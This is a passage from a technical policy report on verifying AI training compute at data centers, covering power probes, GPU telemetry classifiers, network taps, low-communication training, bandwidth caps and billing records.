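Suppose, for illustration, that 32% of a run of 10^26 operations went to reinforcement learning and that most of this was inference. Up to 3.2 × 10^25 operations, about three times the EU threshold, would then leave no training rhythm. The verifier would still detect the pre-training but would underestimate the size of the run. If the developer started from a model it had already trained elsewhere, the verifier might have little to detect.

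The legal definition of training compute doesn't match the electrical pattern either. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, counts training compute using the EU's guidelines. It multiplies the number of accelerators in each block of identical hardware by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. Each reinforcement-learning stage included 32 B200 GPUs that only ran other models to score the attempts. The developer counts those GPUs as a separate block of training hardware, although their work would look like inference on a power meter.

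## Moving the sensor closer: current probes on racks and boards

A meter on a site's main supply measures the combined power draw of everything behind it. Other jobs can mask a small training run there, and batteries can smooth out the run's regular swings in power. A sensor on a single circuit board, which carries one or a few accelerators, avoids most of these problems. It also leaves the verifier less to estimate. Baker and colleagues note that a meter further out also covers other processors, network chips and cooling, whose energy the verifier has to subtract. But the verifier needs many more sensors and much closer access to monitor individual boards, and the readings may expose the operator's secrets.

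Google's Ironwood TPU racks show where such sensors could go. According to Makhija (2025), in *TPU Rack Overview*, each rack takes in alternating current at 416 volts and has its own rectifiers, battery backup and monitoring tray. Each tray of accelerators holds four TPUs, and a rack holds 16 of these trays, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025*. If the example campus used the same layout, the verifier would need:

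| Where the sensors go | Sensors needed | Accelerators per sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Site supply | A few | Up to 100,000 |
| Rack input | 1,563 | 64 |
| TPU tray | 25,000 | 4 |
| Single chip | 100,000 | 1 |

Measuring single chips could be much harder than measuring trays, because it may mean redesigning the server to fit a connecting piece between each chip and its power supply. Makhija lists high power swings during synchronous training among the challenges for these racks, so the training signal probably exists on TPUs too. However, the published tests of current probes have all used a single NVIDIA GPU.

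### A clamp on one power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe called a Rogowski coil around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200. The coil is a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, so nobody has to cut the cable or install software. It doesn't register steady current, so it can't replace an energy meter.

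They made 930 ordinary recordings of five seconds each, taking about 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 covered 17 open-weight language models doing inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, signal processing and an idle GPU. They reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how the variation in current is spread across frequencies. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, then labeled each recording as AI training, AI inference or non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

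The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the short step at the end of each iteration in which the chip changes the model's parameters. The current dips during this step, probably because the chip's arithmetic circuits spend much of it waiting for memory. Each chip must make these updates even if it doesn't wait for the others, so a board-level probe should be able to detect asynchronous training that leaves no synchronized pattern in the site's power draw. The probe would not detect this sign on GPUs in a reinforcement-learning run that only generate or score attempts, because they make no updates.

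The inference recordings covered only the processing of whole blocks of text, not step-by-step generation. That made the comparison fair, since each model's training and inference runs had the same batch size and differed only in the task. But it left out much of what a real inference service does.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The ranges below show how often the classifier still recognized training, with 95% intervals over the 17 models:

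| What the classifier had learned from | Three easier disguises | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| Ordinary work and the other three disguises | 99–100% | 48–88% |
| The same, plus a separate test for the update's dip | Not needed | 98–100% |

The separate test looks for a single deep dip anywhere in the recording, while the classifier's 30 numbers describe the full five seconds and can average the dip away. Gargiulo and Kulp set the test's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add false alarms when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

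Disguising the training reduced the amount of training data processed per second by 28.1–69.3%. At those rates, the 29-day run of 10^26 operations on the example campus would take 40 to 94 days. The hardest disguise also limited which model parameters could change, so it would probably suit fine-tuning better than training a frontier model from scratch.

### The chip's own readings

NVIDIA GPUs already report their own power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, so a verifier could try to do without probes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine such readings, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. A classifier trained on eight of the GPU models scored above 99% on the ninth, which suggests the approach transfers well across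 NVIDIA's GPUs. They did not test TPUs.

The 98.2% covers all the runs, including disguises of kinds the classifier had already learned. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. To estimate how it would handle a new disguise, they left one family at a time out of the training data. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% with the addition of disguises that exploited its inner workings. In the hardest case, accuracy was 42.6%. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

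Disguised training was easier to catch when it ran across several GPUs, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging because a large run needs many chips, but the largest machine tested had only eight GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the verifier an advantage. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and an operator can spread the energy use over time but can't eliminate it. This helps only if the verifier knows how much text the chips processed, because a training job may use the same energy as a larger inference job.

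False alarms are a problem at this scale. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work. If the example campus did only inference and the rate stayed the same, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of the campus's 100,000 accelerators at any time.

The readings also update slowly. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that the power reading on NVIDIA GPUs refreshes about ten times a second, compared with millions of times for a clamp-on probe. A greater weakness is that the readings pass through software the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could forge the readings or replay old ones, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if hardware protects the readings from tampering. That requirement brings back on-chip metering and the problems it has when the firm runs its own fleet.

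An outside meter can also record activity that the chip's readings miss. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power the GPU reported with the power measured at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 W more than the GPU reported. During four of the disguise families, the difference was 180–230 W because the main processor was working hard to run the disguise.

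### Recognizing declared work

Both classifiers need examples of training, and they do best with examples of every disguise an operator might use. Scher and Thiergart expected operators to fool such classifiers easily, perhaps by making training 20% slower, so they suggested another approach. An inspector would read the code of a permitted job while recording the chips' power draw. Later, the verifier would check only that the power draw stayed close to that baseline. Hidden training would then have to look like a particular declared job, which is harder than just looking unlike training.

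Kimpson calls this a signature check and tested it on one H200, using a small language model of 168 million parameters and a probe on the H200's power cable. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The 23.4 hours of recordings also included ordinary training, disguised training and non-AI work.

The monitor records current in overlapping five-second windows, one starting every second, and summarizes each window with 25 numbers. An isolation forest, fitted only to declared work, scores how unusual each window is. It splits the data at random repeatedly, and unusual windows are isolated after fewer splits. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows in a second set of declared recordings exceed. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed this threshold.

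The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training, without having learned from any of them. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full. Of these, 47 began when an alarm was already on, so they are weaker evidence of detection. For the remaining 141, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

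The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The half hour of text generation produced no alarms, but it was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The test day included no separate recordings of prompt reading.

An alarm also establishes less than a classifier's verdict, because it shows only that the chip's activity differed from what was declared, which may have nothing to do with training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it flagged training runs that discarded every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which doesn't by itself establish a violation. The comparison works only if the rules require the operator to declare everything it runs.

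The signature check is practical for a firm that designs its own chips because the verifier records the declared work on the operator's hardware and doesn't need its own TPUs to practice on. Baker and colleagues proposed a version in which the verifier records signatures on its own chips. That avoids relying on recordings made on the operator's premises, but the verifier needs similar chips, and the signatures have to carry over from its hardware to the operator's.

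Kimpson also tried two classifiers built using Gargiulo and Kulp's method. The one trained on ordinary work completely missed the best-hidden run. The one also trained on disguised work caught it, but labeled all the declared prompt reading as training. A classifier trained on recordings from the same GPU did almost as well as the signature check. Classifiers therefore seem to struggle with work they were not trained on, which a verifier would often encounter at a large AI company.

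### When the reference recordings are wrong

The signature check depends on its reference, which consists of the recordings that the model learns from and the recordings that set its threshold. Kimpson changed each part in turn:

| Model learned from | Threshold set from | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, reading prompts, idling | Generating text, idling | Found all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
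| Generating text | Generating text | Flagged, but 164 of 188 episodes began during an alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating text | Generating text, idling | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |

In the second row, someone forgot to record the idle GPU. Idling then sets off the alarm almost constantly, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. In the third row, idling is missing from the model but present in the threshold recordings. The model therefore gives idling a high score, which pushes the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then never raises an alarm, and this can happen without anyone cheating.

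An operator could deliberately cause the same lack of alarms by training a model while the verifier was recording, and very little training is enough. When training made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, or 90 seconds, the monitor missed the best-hidden run completely. When one kind of training made up 7% of the recordings that the monitor's own model learned from, the monitor missed a separate run of the same kind. Declared work did not set off more alarms in either case.

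Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and know that no training is running at the time. Kimpson compares this to warhead verification, in which inspectors check each item against a template and the hard part is showing that the template is genuine. Recording over several days also helps, because references made from about four minutes of text generation on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

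The verifier should also test the monitor by having the operator run known training. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the silent monitor in the table flagged only 0.17%. But after 90 seconds of training had contaminated the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run. At least some of the test runs therefore need to resemble declared work as closely as hidden training would.

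These results also suggest a limit that Kimpson did not test directly. If an operator openly trains models at a site, the reference has to include that training, so the monitor may fail to flag undeclared training of a similar kind. Like the site-level detector, the monitor looks most useful where the operator has declared only inference.

Even there, the reference could become large. Kimpson recorded one small model, whereas Google serves many models under changing loads, and a new model or major software update might need another witnessed recording. Google's newest chips may help a little because they have separate designs for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i), as Vahdat describes in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. A hall full of 8i chips would at least be consistent with a declaration of inference, but it would not prove it, since Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably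 adapt some existing inference chips for training without much effort.

### How many boards need a probe

Putting a probe on every accelerator would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that a worldwide regime with small error bars could need millions of devices, and Enskat and Wiesner note that external power meters don't scale easily to large clusters. But a large training run uses many boards at once, so the verifier can probe only a sample of them.

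Suppose a share p of the boards runs undeclared work. A board chosen at random is innocent with probability 1 − p, and n such boards are all innocent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one probe is on a board running undeclared work is therefore:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the example campus, with one accelerator per board:

| Undeclared run | Share of boards | Probes for a 95% chance | Probes for a 99% chance |
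|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32% | 8 | 12 |
| 10^26 operations in a year | 7.9% | 37 | 56 |
| 10^25 operations in 90 days | 3.2% | 93 | 142 |
| 10^25 operations in a year | 0.8% | 373 | 574 |

Fewer than 400 probes would probably be enough even for the smallest of these runs, because n depends on the share of boards and hardly at all on the size of the site. The formula slightly understates the chance, since a verifier would not pick the same board twice. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes random sampling as the basis of many verification regimes, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections.

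Sampling is much less likely to catch small violations. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that a random audit of 10% of items will almost certainly include at least one bad item if there are fifty, but has only a 10% chance of doing so if there is just one. The verifier also needs a complete list of boards to sample from.

A probe on the right board must also recognize the work. If it does so with probability d, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. With d at 48%, the low end for the hardest disguise before the separate dip test, detecting the smallest run would take about 780 probes instead of 373. Even that figure is optimistic because it assumes that the probes succeed or fail independently, while a disguise that works on one board will probably work on the next.

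More probes also mean more false alarms. If each of 373 probes raised one every 8.8 hours, the total would be about 42 an hour. A verifier could ignore brief alarms and look for boards that stay in alarm for hours, since a long training run should keep them in that state. Nobody has tested how well this works on a busy inference service.

The formula also assumes that the operator doesn't know which boards carry working probes, or can't act on that knowledge. If the operator does know and can run undeclared work on other boards, the chance of detection falls to zero for any n that leaves enough boards unmonitored. This is a serious problem in a self-operated fleet, because the same firm can see the clamps and decides where every job runs. A customer on a rented cloud usually can't do either. The verifier could put identical housings on all the boards and activate only some of them, but that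 would give up much of the saving from sampling.

Moving the probes at random also makes them harder to avoid and lets a few probes cover many boards. If 32 probes stayed in place, there would be only a 23% chance that at least one was on a board used by the year-long run of 10^25 operations. If the verifier moved them to new random boards every month, they would cover 384 board positions in a year, and the chance would rise to 95%.

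Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a similar scheme for inspecting logs stored on the chips. If an operator uses fewer chips for longer to avoid detection, each chip goes through more rounds of inspection. In the cases Shavit calculated, stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%. Unlike a log, which preserves evidence of past work, a probe has to be on the board while the undeclared job is running.

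### What a probe could reveal about a model

An operator has good reason to worry about a sensor this close to its chips. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held an electromagnetic probe over a small NVIDIA GPU and recovered parameters of a neural network from the GPU's emissions. They also picked up signals related to a language model's parameters through glass from a larger GPU 100 cm away, but they describe that part as exploratory.

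Those attacks were far more intrusive than a current clamp. The close-range probe took 20 billion readings a second, and the attackers knew what data the network was processing. A verifier can manage with far fewer readings, since accuracy on ordinary work was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings to about 38,000 readings a second. A probe limited to that speed would be about 500,000 times slower than the attackers' probe, so it seems unlikely to expose a large model's parameters.

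A model's architecture is harder to protect. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used only an ordinary user's access to a machine to infer details of the layers and attention heads (components that relate parts of the input to one another) of publicly available models from a GPU's power and temperature. TPUs may also be vulnerable, since *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which proposes protection for Google's small Edge TPUs, cites a framework for extracting a network's design settings.

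Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices on site under the operator's supervision, and that the operator open a random sample to check for hidden functions. A probe could also do its calculations internally and report only whether it was in alarm, so the raw current readings would never leave the device.

Making the reference may expose more than the probe does, because the inspector has to know what code is running. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures AI code will be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons, so a firm that accepts a clamp on its power cables may still refuse to let an inspector read its code.

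## Network traffic: what the links between chips, buildings and users reveal

Network traffic is more direct evidence of computation than the electrical current a probe measures, which is a side effect. The traffic contains the data the chips are working on, such as users' requests, the model's answers, or the gradients that chips exchange in training. But encryption hides most of this data from outsiders, and the most informative links run entirely inside the operator's buildings.

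### Three kinds of link

External links carry requests and answers between a site and its users. Long-distance fiber connects the operator's sites. A much faster network, called the fabric, connects the accelerators within a site.

Anyone monitoring a link can keep a byte count, a flow record or a full capture. A byte count gives the amount of data that crossed the link. A flow record also lists the two addresses involved and the start and end times. A full capture copies the data itself.

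| Link | Who can record it | What encryption leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| Site to outside world | The operator, and internet carriers on their own lines | Byte counts and usually flow records |
| Between the operator's sites | The operator, and the fiber's owner if the operator leases it | Byte counts, but no flow records if the operator encrypts the whole link |
| Fabric inside a cluster | The operator | Byte counts at switches and network cards |

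Carriers are a less useful independent source when a firm runs its own network. A request to one of Google's models may enter Google's network in one city and travel over Google's links to a data center in another. The carrier can count the request but can't tell which site answered it. To measure one site's traffic, a verifier would need either Google's figures or its own counter at the building.

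### Text is small and gradients are large

Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which average about four bytes each. A service that produces a million tokens a second sends about 4 MB of text a second. In training, each copy of the model exchanges a gradient, which contains one number per parameter. If the model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange involves 2 TB, as much as the text service sends in nearly six days. With one exchange per ten-second iteration, each copy would send and receive about 200 GB a second.

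In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured traffic between two servers with two A100s each. In this small-scale test, traffic averaged about 1 GB a second during training and 10 kB a second during inference, a 100,000-fold difference.

Real services send more than the bare text. According to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a chatbot that streams its answer one token at a time wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. In their example, a site has 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The site generates 0.8 GB of text a second but sends out 40 GB. A verifier therefore has to know the format to convert bytes into tokens.

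If a training run fits on one site, its gradients stay on that site. Suppose the example campus trains a trillion-parameter model with 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needs about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, or 67 TB of text. Over 29 days, that text comes in at an average of 27 MB a second, less than a thousandth of the rate at which the busy chatbot site sends data out. The finished model is a single file of about 2 TB and may never leave the site.

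### Full power and little traffic

A site that draws full power but sends little to users is consistent with a training run. Suppose the example campus draws its full 100 MW and sends out a million tokens a second. If each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second, 500 of the campus's 100,000 accelerators could generate all that text. Even at 200 tokens a second, the text would need only 5,000 accelerators, and the other 95% would be doing something else.

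Chips that compute heavily but send little data to outside users aren't necessarily training a model. The firm's own staff may be using its models, in which case the answers can stay on its network. The models may be writing synthetic data to train other models later. AI agents may be doing research, writing code and running experiments for days to produce a short report. Some services for outside users also need a lot of computation for each byte they send. Many models write out long reasoning that the user never receives, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin found long gaps between transfers when they generated short videos.

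AI developers publish little about how much inference they run for themselves, so a verifier doesn't know what level is normal. The legal categories also overlap, since some of this inference is part of training. Scher and Thiergart warn that producing synthetic data could come to use most of the compute in training, with model updates using only a small share.

Byte counts are more useful for checking a specific declaration. If an operator said 80,000 of the campus's accelerators were serving a public chatbot, outgoing traffic should be about 32 GB a second, based on the figures above, and the operator would need to explain a reading of 0.4 GB a second. If the operator said the same accelerators were doing internal research, the byte count would not be evidence for or against the claim.

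### Fingerprinting what crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would let a verifier check the contents of boundary traffic without reading them. It sits just behind the gateway where the data center decrypts incoming requests. For each group of messages, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the messages.

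Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must give the matching requests and answers to a secure facility, which reruns the declared model and checks that it produces the same answers. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handles.

The design suits a self-operated fleet because neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. In the worst case, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to store 1,260 petabytes of messages a year, on hard drives that cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

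Nobody has built the complete device, but Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports bench tests of the device's central task, hashing traffic. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with artificial traffic on a 400 Gbit/s link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger (at most about 33 million packets a second), but fell behind when they were 512 bytes or smaller. A specialized network processor reached only 162 Gbit/s.

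Chatbot traffic is a difficult case, because 200 million tokens a second, each in its own packet, is six times what the server managed. Grouping ten tokens per message would reduce the rate to 20 million messages a second. Cankaya and colleagues recommend grouping for a different reason. If each token is hashed separately, a verifier could identify it by trying the whole vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

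Some data could still leave unnoticed. The largest gap arises because a repeated run may not match the original exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a 1 TB model could leak from a site with 200,000 fully occupied GPUs in under three days. Software may be able to close this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding that causes these differences on GPUs. For TPUs, such software would probably need details that only Google has.

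More fundamentally, the device makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of a site but does not prevent the work. An operator that trained a model and then used it for research in the same building might need to send out very little. The device also depends on inspectors making sure there is no other way for data to leave.

### Training one model at several sites

When a training run spans several sites, some of its traffic has to cross long-distance links, where a verifier could measure it. With ordinary training, the volume would be easy to notice. Google DeepMind has been reducing that volume with a family of methods called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication).

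In the original version, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on different data for H iterations without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

M is the number of sites, θ_start is the set of parameters they all started from, and θ_m is the set that site m has reached. An optimizer uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site continues from the result. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, but each exchange is still a burst as large as the model.

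A later version divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which turns the bursts into a steadier flow. The newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also removes the waiting. A program running on ordinary processors merges whichever copies are available while every site keeps training. The model has 24 fragments, and each is due for an exchange every 24 iterations.

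The paper simulates the bandwidth that eight data centers would need to train a model with 5 billion parameters, if each iteration took one second and the chips spent 95% of their time computing. Ordinary training would need 198 Gbit/s. Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s if the sites sent each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which is 236 times less than ordinary training. Compressing to 4 bits raised a smaller model's error by only 0.09% in a test, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%, so this form of compression may not reduce bandwidth much further.

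Google DeepMind has also tried the method on real long-distance links. According to the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over connections of 2–5 Gbit/s. The run was about as fast as one in a single data center and more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. The paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived" because a serious project would have reserved more bandwidth.

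These models are far smaller than frontier models, but the quality results are encouraging for developers. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size in the paper's main comparison, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0% on text benchmarks, against 67.8% for ordinary training, and 55.3% on image benchmarks, against 56.2%. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, reports that a different group used a method called DiLoCoX to partly train a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over simulated 1 Gbit/s links, 357 times faster than a standard method.

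If bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of parameters and shrinks in proportion to the length of an iteration, a rough estimate for a frontier run with a trillion parameters and ten-second iterations is 0.84 × 200 ÷ 10, or about 17 Gbit/s. That adds up to 5.5 petabytes in thirty days, which would stand out on a link that normally carries little. But a byte count alone probably wouldn't reveal the run, because the chatbot site with 100,000 GPUs sends out 320 Gbit/s, and operators also move backups, training data and copies of models between sites.

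Newer variants may make the traffic even harder to recognize, although they are designed for efficiency. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact exchange among all sites with approximate exchanges. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) treats each exchange as an event that an operator can schedule around other work on shared infrastructure, so the timing of exchanges would depend partly on that work.

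Light traffic between two sites is therefore no longer good evidence that they are training separate models. The verifier needs the contents of the traffic, or at least a checkable explanation of each large flow. Douillard describes Google's plans to use spare computing capacity wherever it is and to mix generations of TPU in one run. The set of sites training a model could then change from day to day, which makes this need more pressing.

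Decoupled DiLoCo weakens other evidence less. Each site still trains in the ordinary synchronized way, so its power draw should still rise and fall in a regular pattern. But the sites no longer need to synchronize with one another. A verifier could still detect training at each site but would find it harder to show that the sites were working on the same model, which matters when legal requirements depend on the number of operations in a single run.

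### Taps inside the cluster

A more ambitious proposal is to sample the fabric's own traffic with network taps, the second of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. The samples have to be small because a tap on a server's network connection handles around 100 GB a second, and a tap on the links between chips handles terabytes. Each tap would fill a 1 TB drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. If the example campus had one tap at 100 GB a second for every four accelerators, its 25,000 taps would handle up to 2.5 petabytes a second in total. Keeping one byte in a million would still produce up to 216 TB a day.

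Baker and colleagues sketch how the records would become evidence:

1. The verifier installs tamper-evident taps, and inspectors check that the chips have no other way to exchange much data.
2. The taps log random samples of everything going in and out, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate.
3. On hardware that both sides have secured, the verifier runs some of the kernels again to check that the chip's instructions do what the operator says they do.
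4. The verifier compares the kernels and the other data with the operator's declaration, to confirm that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else.

They call the last step, comparing the declared code with the traffic, "an unsolved problem". The verifier could predict the traffic from the declared code or infer the code from the traffic. Either way, it has to account for everything the cluster did, which ordinary re-execution does not attempt. If the comparison worked, it would provide almost as much evidence as on-chip metering is supposed to provide.

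The comparison can still work when training is asynchronous, even though the result depends on which site's update arrives first. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps a log of such events, which the operator can use to repeat a run and get exactly the same model. Google built the log for debugging and testing. A verifier could also ask for it, but would still need the taps to confirm that the log had not been falsified.

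Another obstacle for network taps is that accelerators can encrypt the data they exchange, especially when they use Confidential Computing. To keep the traffic readable, the operator would have to share the keys with secured chips on its own premises or leave that encryption off in normal operation. Confidential Computing can therefore weaken network taps even though it strengthens on-chip verification. Baker and colleagues suggest running occasional Confidential Computing tests on a small part of the hardware.

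The optics are also uncertain. A splitter weakens the light that reaches the receiver, so tapped links may need amplifiers. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists this as an open question, along with how to handle links that spread their data over several lanes. He recommends starting with a demonstration on an inference-only system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the groups Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026) have built prototypes with physical taps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* already treats taps as the default way to gather evidence, with random samples checked later in facilities that have no outside connection. Treating taps as the default seems optimistic for a full-scale cluster.

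### Capping bandwidth instead of reading traffic

A verifier could limit the volume of traffic instead of reading it. Training needs much more communication than inference, so a cap on traffic between groups of chips could make large training runs impractically slow while still allowing inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two forms of this cap. One fixes chips in pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links outside it. The other sets an adjustable limit on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth.

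Scher and Thiergart work through an example based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with pods of 128 chips:

| Traffic in or out of one pod | Rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB/s |
| Suggested cap | 125 KB/s |
| Incoming text for inference | 85 KB/s |

The training figure comes from exchanging 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every 6.2 seconds. The second row assumes that progress in low-communication training makes exchanges 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller. The suggested cap would still make such training about 100 times slower.

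That allowance looks generous compared with the latest results. Decoupled DiLoCo's settings cut the volume by a factor of about 96, because each fragment is sent once every 24 iterations, with a quarter of the bits per number. A 405-billion-parameter model would still need about 1.4 GB a second, roughly 11,000 times the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested an earlier form of DiLoCo, which exchanged data between their two servers once every 500 iterations. Traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Transferring 100 GB takes 28 hours under their own limit of 1 MB a second, and they conclude that the limit remains effective against this method.

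A cap is attractive because it limits the size of a single run without anyone having to know what the run contains. A pod of 128 of the example campus's accelerators performs about 5 × 10^16 operations a second at 40% utilization. On its own, it would need more than six years to reach the EU threshold and 62 years to reach California's. The power measurements in earlier sections can't support such a simple argument.

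The cap has considerable drawbacks, however. Loading the 405-billion-parameter model under it would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed for a short period every 48 hours or so. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 KB a second, which is within their own limit but more than five times Scher and Thiergart's. A cap would also not stop pods from producing synthetic data for a training run elsewhere, and it would be useless at a site where the operator is allowed to train.

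How the verifier enforces the cap matters most for a self-operated fleet. The prototype relied on software counters running on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that someone has to vouch for the readings. A chip's own power readings have the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart prefer a physical switch or a slow cable that inspectors and cameras can check. The operator could easily reverse such a cap, but not without being seen.

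### Google's own links

Google connects its TPUs with its own technology, the Inter-Chip Interconnect. Within a rack of 64 chips, the links are mainly copper. Between racks, optical fibers run to optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another.

An optical splitter could copy the light between racks whatever format the data was in, but it would miss data that stayed on copper inside a rack. To interpret the copy, the verifier would have to start from Google's documentation and test whether it was accurate, because Google controls the data format and the meaning of the chips' instructions. The third step in Baker and colleagues' protocol, checking that instructions do what the operator says, is therefore much more important for TPUs than for chips from an outside vendor. Their discussion of chip-to-chip links covers NVIDIA's links, whose proprietary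 design is already a serious obstacle.

The mirrors don't read the data, so an optical circuit switch can't count bytes the way an ordinary network switch does. But the mirrors' positions could be useful evidence, because they determine which racks can exchange data directly. If the mirrors join eight racks, for example, that group has at most 512 chips. A verifier that can check the connections independently could limit the size of each group without seeing any data. Two racks would make a pod of the size that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The verifier would also have to watch the ordinary data-center network, because Decoupled DiLoCo exchanges its fragments over that network.

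Baker and colleagues class all network taps as off-chip, which is physically accurate. For a self-operated fleet, though, it seems more useful to classify taps by how much the verifier must rely on the operator. A tap at the building's boundary or on an ordinary network link can use equipment chosen by the verifier and publicly documented formats, so it still counts as facility monitoring, as a power meter does.

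Tapping the links between individual TPUs is closer to chip-level metering than to data-center monitoring. Google would probably have to redesign the server to fit the tap, explain the data format and supply the hardware for rerunning the work. The main remaining advantage over on-chip metering is that the verifier's own device would sign the log with the verifier's key. Google then couldn't quietly rewrite the record, but the verifier would still depend on Google to interpret it.

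## Billing and scheduling records: what the operator already counts

Large cloud companies already record which jobs ran on which chips so that they can bill customers, share hardware among their own teams and find faults. These records cover every accelerator in a fleet and include facts that no power meter or network tap can supply, such as which team ran a job. But most of them measure how long a chip was reserved, not how many operations it performed. And if the firm under inspection runs its own fleet, it writes all of these records itself.

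### What each record measures

Google's customers can download detailed bills. According to Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export*, each row covers one hour and lists the amount of usage, its unit, the location, the project and any labels on the hardware.

Cloud operators measure the usage of a rented chip in time. According to an archived copy of *Cloud TPU pricing*, Google Cloud charges for a TPU for as long as it is in a ready state. For training on its Vertex AI service, Google Cloud charges from when it provides the hardware until the job ends. A customer who leaves a chip idle therefore pays the same as one who keeps it busy.

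Google has long used a scheduler called Borg to decide which machines run its own jobs. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system for ordinary processors. Every job has a name, an owner and a priority. Teams buy quota, which limits how much hardware they may request at a given priority over a set period, typically months. Higher-priority quota costs more. A database called Infrastore records every job submission and the resources each task used. Google uses these records to charge teams, debug failures and plan capacity.

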